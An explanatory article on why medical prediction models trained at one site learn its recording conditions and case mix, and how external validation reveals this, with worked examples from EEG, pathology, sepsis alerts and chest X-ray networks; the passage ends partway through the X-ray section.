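# Why medical models trained on one clinical dataset learn its recording conditions, and how external validation shows it

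## What a clinical recording contains and what external validation tests

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses measurements of a patient to estimate how likely they are to have or develop a disease. Older models combine a few items such as age and blood pressure. Newer ones use a whole X-ray, a digitised tissue slide or an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Developers fit the model to past cases with a known diagnosis, usually from one or a few sites (the hospitals, laboratories or clinics that recorded the data).

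A medical model trained on one clinical dataset often performs well on new patients from the same site and worse on patients from elsewhere. This can happen because the patients differ or because the model has learned the site's recording conditions, meaning how staff acquired the data, including the device and its settings, the electrode layout, the staining and the file processing. Researchers can check for this through external validation, in which they test the finished model, without retraining it, on data collected elsewhere. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals for the years 2010 to 2023 and found external validation in 3.7 percent of the machine-learning articles, nearly all of them from the last five years. Their search matched only titles, abstracts and keywords, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

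### Disease, patient and acquisition in one signal

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat a medical image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy. Write Y for the disease, Z for the anatomy and X for the image. Where the disease causes what the image shows, the joint probability splits into three factors:

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z)

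P(Y) is how common the disease is, P(Z | Y) is how it appears in the body, and P(X | Z) is how the equipment turns the body into an image. A different scanner or protocol changes only P(X | Z), which Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift. The other two factors depend on the case mix, which includes the patients' ages, the severity of their disease, their other illnesses and how common the disease is among them. The model receives only the image X, which depends on all three factors.

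In X-rays and other medical images, the scanner and protocol affect resolution, contrast, the patient's position and the markings on the image, according to *RadEdit* (2023). *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to detect hip fractures in X-rays. On held-out patients, its AUROC was 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. When the researchers compared fracture patients only with others of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and history of falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the doctor's order, it dropped to 0.52. The network therefore relied mostly on information about who came for an X-ray and how the hospital handled them.

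Technicians fix tissue, slice it, stain it and scan it to make a digital slide. *Machine learning methods for histopathological image analysis* lists fixation time, section thickness, the stain's maker and batch, and the scanner's settings among the factors that alter the image. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut neighbouring sections from a single tumour block for each of 14 tumour types, had 30 British hospital laboratories stain them, and scanned the slides on three machines. The images of each tumour differed even though the tissue was practically the same. In a separate test on other patients, a conventional network trained on slides from one laboratory averaged 82 percent accuracy across the 14 diagnoses on slides from that laboratory and 47 percent on slides stained at 74 institutions.

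*Systems, Subjects, Sessions* (Melnik, Legkov and colleagues, 2017) used EEG to measure the brain's responses to sounds, pictures and movements in the same four healthy people, recorded three times on each of four systems. The systems ranged from 14 to 127 channels and from 128 to 1,024 samples a second, and they differed in montage, the set of electrodes and the voltage differences formed between them. Differences between systems had a measurable effect, accounting for 9 percent of the variance, compared with 32 percent for differences between people and 1 percent for repeat sessions. Four people is a very small sample, however, and the two research-grade systems did not differ significantly from each other.

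### Training, tuning and test sets

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the model's internal parameters, and the tuning set to choose between versions and decide when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to estimate performance on unseen cases. Machine-learning researchers usually call the tuning set the "validation set", but in medicine validation means showing that a system does its intended job, and the two meanings have caused a good deal of confusion. Castro and colleagues warn that teams who reuse the same test set through many rounds of development gradually let its contents leak into the model.

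A patient must appear in only one of the three parts. This is easy to get wrong with EEG, because developers cut each recording into segments of a few seconds and may then shuffle them, which spreads one patient's segments across the parts. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues measured the effect in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024), using recordings from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. A published network design reached 99.8 percent accuracy when segments were shuffled freely, but only 53.0 percent when each person was confined to either training or testing, where guessing would give 50 percent. With shuffled segments, the network had learned to recognise individuals and associate each with a diagnosis.

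The drop was smaller for seizure detection, from 79.1 to 65.1 percent. Every patient contributes both seizure and non-seizure segments, so recognising the patient does not reveal whether a segment contains a seizure. Brookshire and colleagues checked 63 published EEG studies, and only 17 clearly avoided the error.

### Measures of performance

Most models produce a score or an estimated risk, and a threshold turns it into a yes or no. For the first three measures below, suppose a model is applied to 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones.

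| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ill patients whom the model flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients whom it does not flag | 810 of 900, or 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged patients who are ill | 80 of 170, or 47% |
| AUROC | Chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one | Ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, healthy ones 0.5 and 0.1: three of four pairs are in the right order, or 0.75 |
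| Event F1 | Harmonic mean of the share of seizures detected and the share of alarms that are correct | 8 of 10 seizures found, 8 of 12 alarms correct: 0.73 |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies | Of 100 patients given a 20% risk, 10 turn out to be ill: the model overestimates twofold |

Precision depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the same model is used in a clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 are ill, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 8 ill patients and 99 healthy ones, so its precision falls from 47 to 7 percent.

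AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model leaves AUROC unchanged, but the model then underestimates risk, and a fixed threshold catches fewer ill patients. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) warns that a medical AI model can maintain its ranking performance on new data and still give poor decisions and misleading confidence values.

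In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) apply a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack to 38,642 patients outside its training sample. The AUROC was 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about one percent of the prediction. But the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly, was 0.72, so the predictions were too extreme. The model overestimated risk for patients whose predicted risk was above about 20 percent.

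Seizure detection needs event F1 because seizures are rare and their exact start and end are unclear. Brookshire and colleagues used a public dataset with about 47 minutes of seizures in about 128 hours of EEG. A detector that never raised an alarm would label more than 99 percent of that time correctly. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves out specificity and accuracy and counts whole seizures. Under its rules, any overlap between an alarm and a seizure counts as a detection, with a tolerance of 30 seconds before the seizure and 60 seconds after it. It merges events less than 90 seconds apart and splits those longer than five minutes. Other scoring rules give the same detector a different F1, so F1 values from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same rules.

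### Ordinary overfitting and overfitting to recording conditions

Ordinary overfitting occurs when a model fits chance patterns in its training cases. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced it in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients. They fitted a regression model with four real predictors of death and ten columns of random noise to samples of different sizes. In small samples, the AUROC on the training cases ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1, compared with 0.815 for the model fitted to all the patients. Some noise columns correlated with death by chance in those samples. Such correlations differ from sample to sample, so a test on held-out patients detects the overfitting. They also weaken as the sample grows, which reduces the overfitting.

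A model that overfits to recording conditions has learned a regularity that holds throughout the dataset, not an accident of sampling. For instance, one clinic may have recorded mostly patients and another mostly healthy volunteers. Held-out people from the same two clinics follow the same regularity, so using it improves the model's score on an internal test. Correcting the problem requires data in which the regularity does not hold, rather than more data from those clinics.

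Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show the difference with a toy task. They trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. On new pictures with the same layout the network did very well. Once the shapes changed places it fell to guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Position was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to what the label means. (Why training favours such features is a separate matter.)

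*When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, October 2026) examines a clinical dataset with almost the same layout. It contains recordings of 133 people walking over a pressure-sensitive mat, 65 of them with Parkinson's disease. One site supplied 49 patients and no healthy controls, another supplied 49 controls and no patients, and the third supplied 16 patients and 19 controls. Site was therefore a confounder, a variable linked to both the recording and the diagnosis that makes the two appear directly related.

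Two of the three sites each had participants with only one diagnosis, while the third had a mix. No participant appeared in both the training and test sets. A model using 159 gait features to detect Parkinson's disease reached an AUROC of 0.882, but a model given only the site name reached 0.955. Within the mixed site, the gait model reached 0.668, and when it was trained on the other two sites and tested at the mixed one, it reached 0.576. Randomly shuffling the diagnoses across all participants reduced performance to chance. Shuffling them within each site left performance high, because it changed no diagnoses at the two single-diagnosis sites.

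The mixed site had only 35 people, and the 95 percent interval around the 0.668 runs from 0.477 to 0.836, which is consistent with anything from no signal to a good one. The result therefore does not show that gait is useless for diagnosis. It also does not identify the equipment as the cause, since all three sites used the same models of walkway. The controls at the second site were on average 13 years older than the patients at the first, so the model may well have partly learned age.

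To separate the effect of the device from that of the patient, a study needs recordings of the same people on different devices. *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses a Zambian dataset for tuberculosis screening in which an audio recorder and three phones often captured the same participants' coughs at the same moment. Models trained on one device generally had a modestly lower AUROC on another, and only the change of device can explain the loss. When tested on the audio recorder, models trained on a single phone scored between 0.655 and 0.725, and a model trained on all three phones scored 0.732.

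Zhang and colleagues also examined a second dataset, which covered several countries with different devices and tuberculosis rates. Among participants without tuberculosis, the average risk that a model predicted rose with the tuberculosis rate among participants from their country, which accounted for 95 percent of the variation between countries. Devices, clinics and populations all differed between countries, so the model could have been using any of them as a cue. It was largely estimating where a cough came from, and this would have improved its score on a test that used more coughs from the same countries.

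### Internal, temporal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on unseen patients from the dataset it was trained on. Developers may set aside a random portion of the data for testing. In tenfold cross-validation, they train on nine tenths of the data and test on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth has been used for testing. In bootstrapping, they resample the dataset many times, refit the model on each sample, and measure how much better it performs on that sample than on the original data. They then subtract the average difference from the original model's training performance. These methods address ordinary overfitting, but none of them tests how the model performs when something that was constant across the dataset changes. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two halves of a random split independent, since both come from the same source. Pooling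 data from several hospitals does not help if the split is still random, because every hospital then contributes patients to both the training and test sets. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of surgical risk scores, therefore counts studies that split pooled data this way as internal validation.

With data from several sites, researchers can run a harder test called internal-external cross-validation, in which they train the model on all sites but one, test it on the site left out, and repeat this for each site. Collins and colleagues cite a model that predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients. It was built on data from 74,944 patients in nine UK regions, and its AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 whichever region was left out. The method needs both ill and healthy people at each site, so it could not be used on the Parkinson's data. It also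 cannot test how a model performs on equipment that none of the sites has.

Temporal validation tests a model on later patients from the same site, which makes it good at detecting drift. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of kidney injury developed on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003. Over the following nine years, AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as kidney injury became less common. The weakness of temporal validation is that conditions at the site hardly change. *Temporal External Validation of a Customized Fetal Body Mass Index Percentile Model* tested its model on 4,441 later patients from the same centre as the first 7,864, and acknowledges that the two groups shared protocols, equipment, clinical practices and population. A cue that comes from a scanner will keep working as long as the hospital keeps that scanner.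 Many researchers, including Van Calster and colleagues, classify temporal validation as external validation. When recording conditions are the concern, "external" is better reserved for data collected elsewhere.

External validation applies the model to new data exactly as its developers specified it. Riley and colleagues stress that it involves no refitting. Retraining the model at the new hospital would instead test whether the method can learn there too. The more the new setting differs from the original, the more severe the test. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* treats what it calls domain validation, such as trying a rule for adults on children, as the most severe form.

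Testing a model at a second hospital with the same scanner and settings does not show whether the model depends on them. A hospital with different equipment and a different case mix does test this, but either difference could cause a fall in performance there. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external validation a snapshot of one place, one period and one group of patients. They argue that even good results at tens of hospitals would not guarantee a good result at the next.

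## Different patients and different practice: failures between hospitals since 1961

Computer diagnosis ran into trouble between hospitals almost as soon as it began. Warner, Toronto and colleagues (1961), in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, derived an equation to imitate a clinician's reasoning about congenital heart disease (malformations of the heart present from birth). For a disease D and findings x₁ to xₙ, such as a murmur or a sign on the electrocardiogram, it can be written

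P(D | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(D) × P(x₁ | D) × … × P(xₙ | D) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the diseases considered

P(D) is the share of patients who have the disease, and each P(x | D) is the share of patients with that disease who show the finding. Multiplying these conditional probabilities assumes that the findings are independent of each other within a disease. The Salt Lake City team estimated the probabilities from local patients. *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Toronto, Veasy and Warner, 1963) compared the program with three physicians. *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Warner, Toronto and Veasy, 1964) reported that the program was as accurate as an experienced specialist.

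The program then failed on outside data. Bruce and Yarnall followed it up with data from three sites and found that probabilities from one site did not work at another. They attributed this to differences in the conditional probabilities.

In a made-up example, two diseases, A and B, are equally common. Doctors at one hospital record a certain murmur in 80 percent of patients with A and 20 percent of patients with B, so a patient with the murmur has an 80 percent chance of having A. Doctors at a second hospital use the term more loosely and record the murmur in 50 percent of patients with A and 40 percent of patients with B. A patient with the murmur there has a 56 percent chance of having A, but a program using the first hospital's figures still gives 80 percent. The error grows with more findings of this kind, and with three the program gives 98 percent when the correct figure is 66 percent.

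In the 1970s the physician Alvan Feinstein concluded that probabilistic diagnosis was fatally flawed, since the accuracy, frequency and even definitions of clinical observations varied between sites. *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1978), a literature review from a US Navy laboratory, listed the source of a program's data among the variables that affect its accuracy. In the first issue of the journal *Medical Decision Making* in 1981, Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnostic program built from one site's data could work at others. Large surveys had shown that the frequency of diseases and the way patients presented with them varied dramatically from place to place. De Dombal found that probabilities pooled from all the sites worked much better at each site than probabilities borrowed from a single other site, though not quite as well as the site's own.

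### When the patients differ and the model is not at fault

A model's predictions can become less useful at a new hospital even when it has learned nothing wrong, because precision, the share of flagged patients who are actually ill, falls as a disease becomes rarer. At a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity flags 180 ill patients and 80 healthy ones, so its precision is 69 percent. In general practice, where only 20 of 1,000 are ill, the same test flags 18 ill patients and 98 healthy ones. Its precision drops to about 16 percent, although its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

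The same arithmetic can correct a predicted risk. The odds of illness are the probability of illness divided by the probability of health. They are 0.25 at the clinic and about 0.02 in general practice, roughly 12 times lower. If ill patients have the same mix of characteristics in both places, and healthy patients do too, then every patient's odds should fall by that factor in general practice. If the clinic's model predicts a 50 percent risk for a patient, the corrected risk should be about 7.5 percent. Logistic regression adds up weighted patient characteristics to obtain the logarithm of the odds, so the correction lowers its constant term by 2.5 without changing the other coefficients.

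Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, note that risk equations often need such updating when doctors use them in populations with a different prevalence. But the simple correction works only as far as its assumption holds. A disease is usually more common in one place because of differences in causes such as age, diet and medicines, and these can also change which form of the disease people have and how severe it is.

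Moons, Altman and colleagues (2009), in *Prognosis and prognostic research*, describe a rule for excluding deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. In Canadian hospital patients, its sensitivity was 90 percent, and 97 percent of the patients it cleared had no clot. In Dutch general practice, those figures were 79 and 88 percent. Prevalence alone does not change sensitivity, so unless the drop was due to chance, the patients with clots must have differed between the two settings, or doctors must have assessed them differently.

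AUROC depends on how widely patients vary in risk, though not directly on prevalence. In a second made-up case, a model's predicted risks are exactly right. At one hospital, half the patients have a 20 percent risk and half have an 80 percent risk. Of the patients who turn out to be ill, 80 percent come from the high-risk half, and of those who turn out healthy, 80 percent come from the low-risk half. The chance that a random ill patient has a higher score than a random healthy one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Another 0.32 of the pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

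The second hospital receives only doubtful cases, because general practitioners have sent the mild ones home and the obvious ones straight to treatment. Half of its patients have a 40 percent risk and half a 60 percent risk. The AUROC is now 0.36 plus half of 0.48, or 0.60. This is 0.20 lower than at the first hospital, even though calibration is perfect and half the patients are ill at both. No retraining on the same measurements could raise it, because these patients are harder to tell apart.

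### Reproducibility, transportability and the likeness of two samples

In 1999, Justice, Covinsky and Berlin distinguished two properties that a test on new patients can establish, reproducibility and transportability. A model is reproducible if it performs well in new samples from the same population, and transportable if it performs well in a different but related one. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (2026) matches these terms to machine learning's in-distribution and out-of-distribution generalization. In *What do we mean by validating a prognostic model* (2000), Altman and Royston also distinguished statistical validity, or how well predictions agree with outcomes, from clinical validity, or whether predictions are good enough for their medical purpose.

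The distinction between reproducibility and transportability remained hard to apply, because a sample from another hospital may contain almost the same kind of patients. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, therefore proposed measuring how alike the two samples are before interpreting the model's performance. They demonstrated the method on a thrombosis model developed from 1,295 Dutch patients. It calculates a score called the linear predictor, in which each characteristic counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

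LP = −5.02 + 0.71 (male) + 0.76 (oral contraceptive) + 0.50 (cancer) + 0.42 (recent surgery) + 0.67 (no leg injury) + 0.53 (swollen veins) + 1.15 (calf at least 3 cm larger) + 2.43 (abnormal D-dimer)

The predicted risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−LP)). A man with a swollen calf, an abnormal D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting) and no leg injury has an LP of −0.06, which gives a risk of about 48.5 percent. A woman with none of the listed characteristics has an LP of −5.02, which gives a risk of less than 1 percent.

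In step one, the researchers compare the samples in two ways. They pool the patients from both samples and fit a second regression, the membership model, to predict which sample each patient came from. Its inputs include the original model's predictors and the outcome. A membership AUROC near 0.5 means the two groups are practically indistinguishable, and a higher one means they differ. The researchers also compare the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor in the two samples. A different mean points to a different overall risk, while a larger standard deviation means patients vary more, which should raise the original model's AUROC.

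In step two, Debray and colleagues applied the unchanged thrombosis model to three other patient samples and measured its AUROC and calibration. The calibration intercept is 0 when the average prediction is right, negative when the model overestimates risk and positive when it underestimates risk.

| Sample | Setting | Patients | With thrombosis | Membership AUROC | Model AUROC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
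|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Primary care | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
| Validation 1 | Primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| Validation 2 | Primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Validation 3 | Secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

Step three is to interpret the two sets of results together. The patients in validation 1 closely resembled the original ones, so good performance there showed little more than reproducibility. Their odds of thrombosis were still only about 0.6 times the predicted odds, which adjusting the model's constant term corrects. Validations 2 and 3 contained clearly different patients and so tested transportability. The model's AUROC was higher in both than in the development sample, as Debray and colleagues had expected from the wider spread of the linear predictor. A higher AUROC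 at a new hospital may therefore only mean that its patients are easier to rank by risk.

Validation 3 also shows that a model can underestimate risk even when prevalence is similar. Thrombosis was about as common as in the development sample, but only 52 percent of the patients had an abnormal D-dimer, compared with 69 percent originally. The model therefore predicted lower risks, but the actual odds of thrombosis were nearly twice the predicted odds. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacked important predictors.

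The membership model compares patients only on the variables it receives, so it cannot detect a difference in equipment or record-keeping that leaves those variables unchanged. It can also overfit, and it normally requires patient-level data from the development study, which outside researchers often lack. Researchers apply the same idea to richer data when they train a classifier to tell which dataset an image or EEG recording came from. This dataset-identity test can detect differences between devices as well as between patients.

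### Schizophrenia models that failed in other trials

Machine learning raised hopes that a model could choose a treatment for each patient by finding patterns too complex for a short formula. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested this with five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. All five used the same symptom scale, compared a drug with a placebo and measured outcomes after four weeks. One trial enrolled adults in a first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, and the other two enrolled older adults and teenagers.

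The researchers trained models on 217 variables from the start of treatment, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict which of 1,513 patients would be in remission at week four. They used the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing would score 0.5.

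| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Tests clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial (tenfold cross-validation) | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 occurred within the trials. This was ordinary overfitting, which is unsurprising with 217 variables and as few as 99 patients in the smallest trial. The rest, from 0.60 to 0.54, occurred between trials and removed more than half of the models' small cross-validated advantage over chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that good models fail in new trials, because none of its models was good to begin with. It is stronger evidence against trusting cross-validation within a single dataset, since even the models that did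 well in it were little better than chance in other trials.

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The patients may have differed too much between trials, although even the most similar trials did not predict each other reliably. The data may have lacked the most important information, such as patients' social circumstances. Finally, outcomes may depend on how each trial recruited and treated people. These procedures are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on that trial cannot learn their effect. Pooling four trials adds variation, but it gives the model only four sets of procedures to learn from. The drug company Janssen funded all of these trials, and ordinary clinics differ from each other more than the trials did.

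### How doctors' decisions become inputs

A model can fail at a new hospital even when the patients and their care are similar, because researchers overfitted it or let information about the answer leak into its inputs. In sepsis studies, a common leak occurs when developers end the records of patients with sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to infection) at its onset but keep the whole stay for everyone else. The model can then identify patients without sepsis by events that usually precede discharge, such as coming off a ventilator. Models can also fail because two hospitals file the same blood test under different codes or use one name for measurements in different units.

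A model can also mislead when doctors use it to choose different care from the care its training patients received. In 1997, researchers built a model to predict death from pneumonia in patients receiving usual hospital care, hoping to identify those whom doctors could safely treat at home. Patients with asthma were more likely than others to survive, because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model's prediction was correct for asthma patients treated that way, but would have been dangerously wrong for one sent home.

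Better study design can prevent many of these errors, but a hospital record will still contain only what somebody decided to measure. Staff usually order a test because they suspect something, so the order itself is informative. For example, a hospital might measure lactate, a blood chemical that doctors check when they suspect sepsis, in 60 percent of patients with sepsis and 6 percent of the others. If 5 percent of all patients have sepsis, the presence of a lactate result raises the probability to 34 percent before anyone reads the value. At a hospital that measures lactate in everyone, the presence of a result doesn't help identify who has sepsis. A model that had learned the first hospital's testing pattern would overestimate the risk of every patient at the second.

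A model can also learn from the hour of a test, the day of the week, the doctor who ordered it and the patient's treatment. An antibiotic order predicts sepsis very well, mainly because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. Human experts use such information too. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who requested an X-ray and why. But a model cannot distinguish patterns that come from the disease from those that come from the routines of the hospital that supplied its training data.

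### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known test of these problems examined the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It was a penalised logistic regression, similar to the thrombosis formula, and it calculated a score from the patient's record every 15 minutes.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alarms in 6,971 stays (18 percent) and still missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67 percent). Only about 12 percent of the alarms were correct, so staff would have had to examine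 eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, the group for whom a warning would have mattered most.

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich, 2021) reports that Epic disputed the study. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (University of Michigan IHPI, 2021), Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after clinicians had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of a new hospital, a new definition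 of sepsis and stricter timing, which the study does not separate.

Other hospitals obtained very different results with the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7 percent, so chance explains almost none of the variation between results. Even modest differences produce a high index in samples this large, but the average is still a poor guide to any particular hospital.

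Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust the model to the hospital's own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems as the new version went into use. They used one definition of sepsis throughout and, to compare the sites, set the threshold at each one to detect 60 percent of cases.

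| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Sepsis beginning in the emergency department | AUROC | Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

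The new version outperformed the old one at every health system. The old version, run silently on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 across the systems. That spread is more informative than the gap Michigan found in 2021, because this time every site used the same definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues attribute much of the new version's variation to case mix. It did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops later, in patients already in hospital for something else, is more complex and harder to predict.

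Prevalence also affects precision here. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. At Oregon's prevalence, MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity would have given a precision of about 50 percent. The thresholds are a more immediate problem for a hospital buying the software. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would detect fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

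Hospital routine also determined which patients the model could assess. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, because these early scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan, so the published AUROCs leave out many people who were ill on arrival.

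The first version used antibiotic orders as predictors, which may have helped it recognise sepsis that doctors were already treating. For the new version, the researchers repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the model's performance did not depend only on what doctors had already ordered. However, the definition of sepsis still required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. The analysis therefore counted a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated as not having it, and if the model also missed that patient, it scored the miss as a correct prediction.

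All four health systems had adjusted the second version to their own records before using it, so the results don't show how well it would perform at a hospital that installed it unchanged. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

A model can sometimes be fitted to a new site by retraining only part of it. De Fauw and colleagues built a system that recommends referrals from three-dimensional scans of the retina. One network outlines the layers of tissue in the scan, and a second makes the recommendation from that outline. The system made errors in 5.5 percent of cases on the type of scanner it was trained on and 46 percent on another type. Retraining only the first network on scans from the new type reduced the error rate there to 3 percent. This worked because the researchers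 knew which anatomical structures linked the scan to the disease and could label them by hand, but no one has a comparable list for most of what a hospital record contains.

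## Chest X-ray networks that recognised the hospital, from 2018

In 2017, researchers who trained neural networks on X-rays generally assumed that a good result on a large held-out test set predicted how the network would perform elsewhere. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network on ChestX-ray14, then the largest public set of chest X-rays, with 112,120 images of 30,805 patients at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. On 420 images from 389 held-out patients, the network's F1 for pneumonia (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) was 0.435. Four radiologists averaged 0.387, and the researchers described the network's level as "exceeding practicing radiologists". In a larger test on a fifth of the dataset, its AUROC for pneumonia was 0.768.

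No patient appeared in both the training and test sets, so the internal validation avoided the most common error. But every image came from one centre. Rajpurkar and colleagues discussed the lack of side views and patient histories as limitations, and did not mention the lack of a second hospital.

Computer scientists working with ordinary photographs already had reason to doubt such tests. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets and trained a simple classifier to name the dataset each image came from. It was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing. When they used only cropped images of cars from five datasets, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. One dataset favoured side views and another racing cars. Programs trained to find cars in one dataset did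 about half as well, on average, on the others. Newer networks are much better at naming the source. *A Decade’s Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports 84.7 percent accuracy among three large collections of photographs, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from outside the NIH. Their dataset contained 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They knew of no earlier study that had tested an X-ray network on external data.

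| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | X-rays with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 50 | 1.0% |

The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held out a fifth of the patients at each of these two sites for testing, and kept all the Indiana images for external validation. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

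| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

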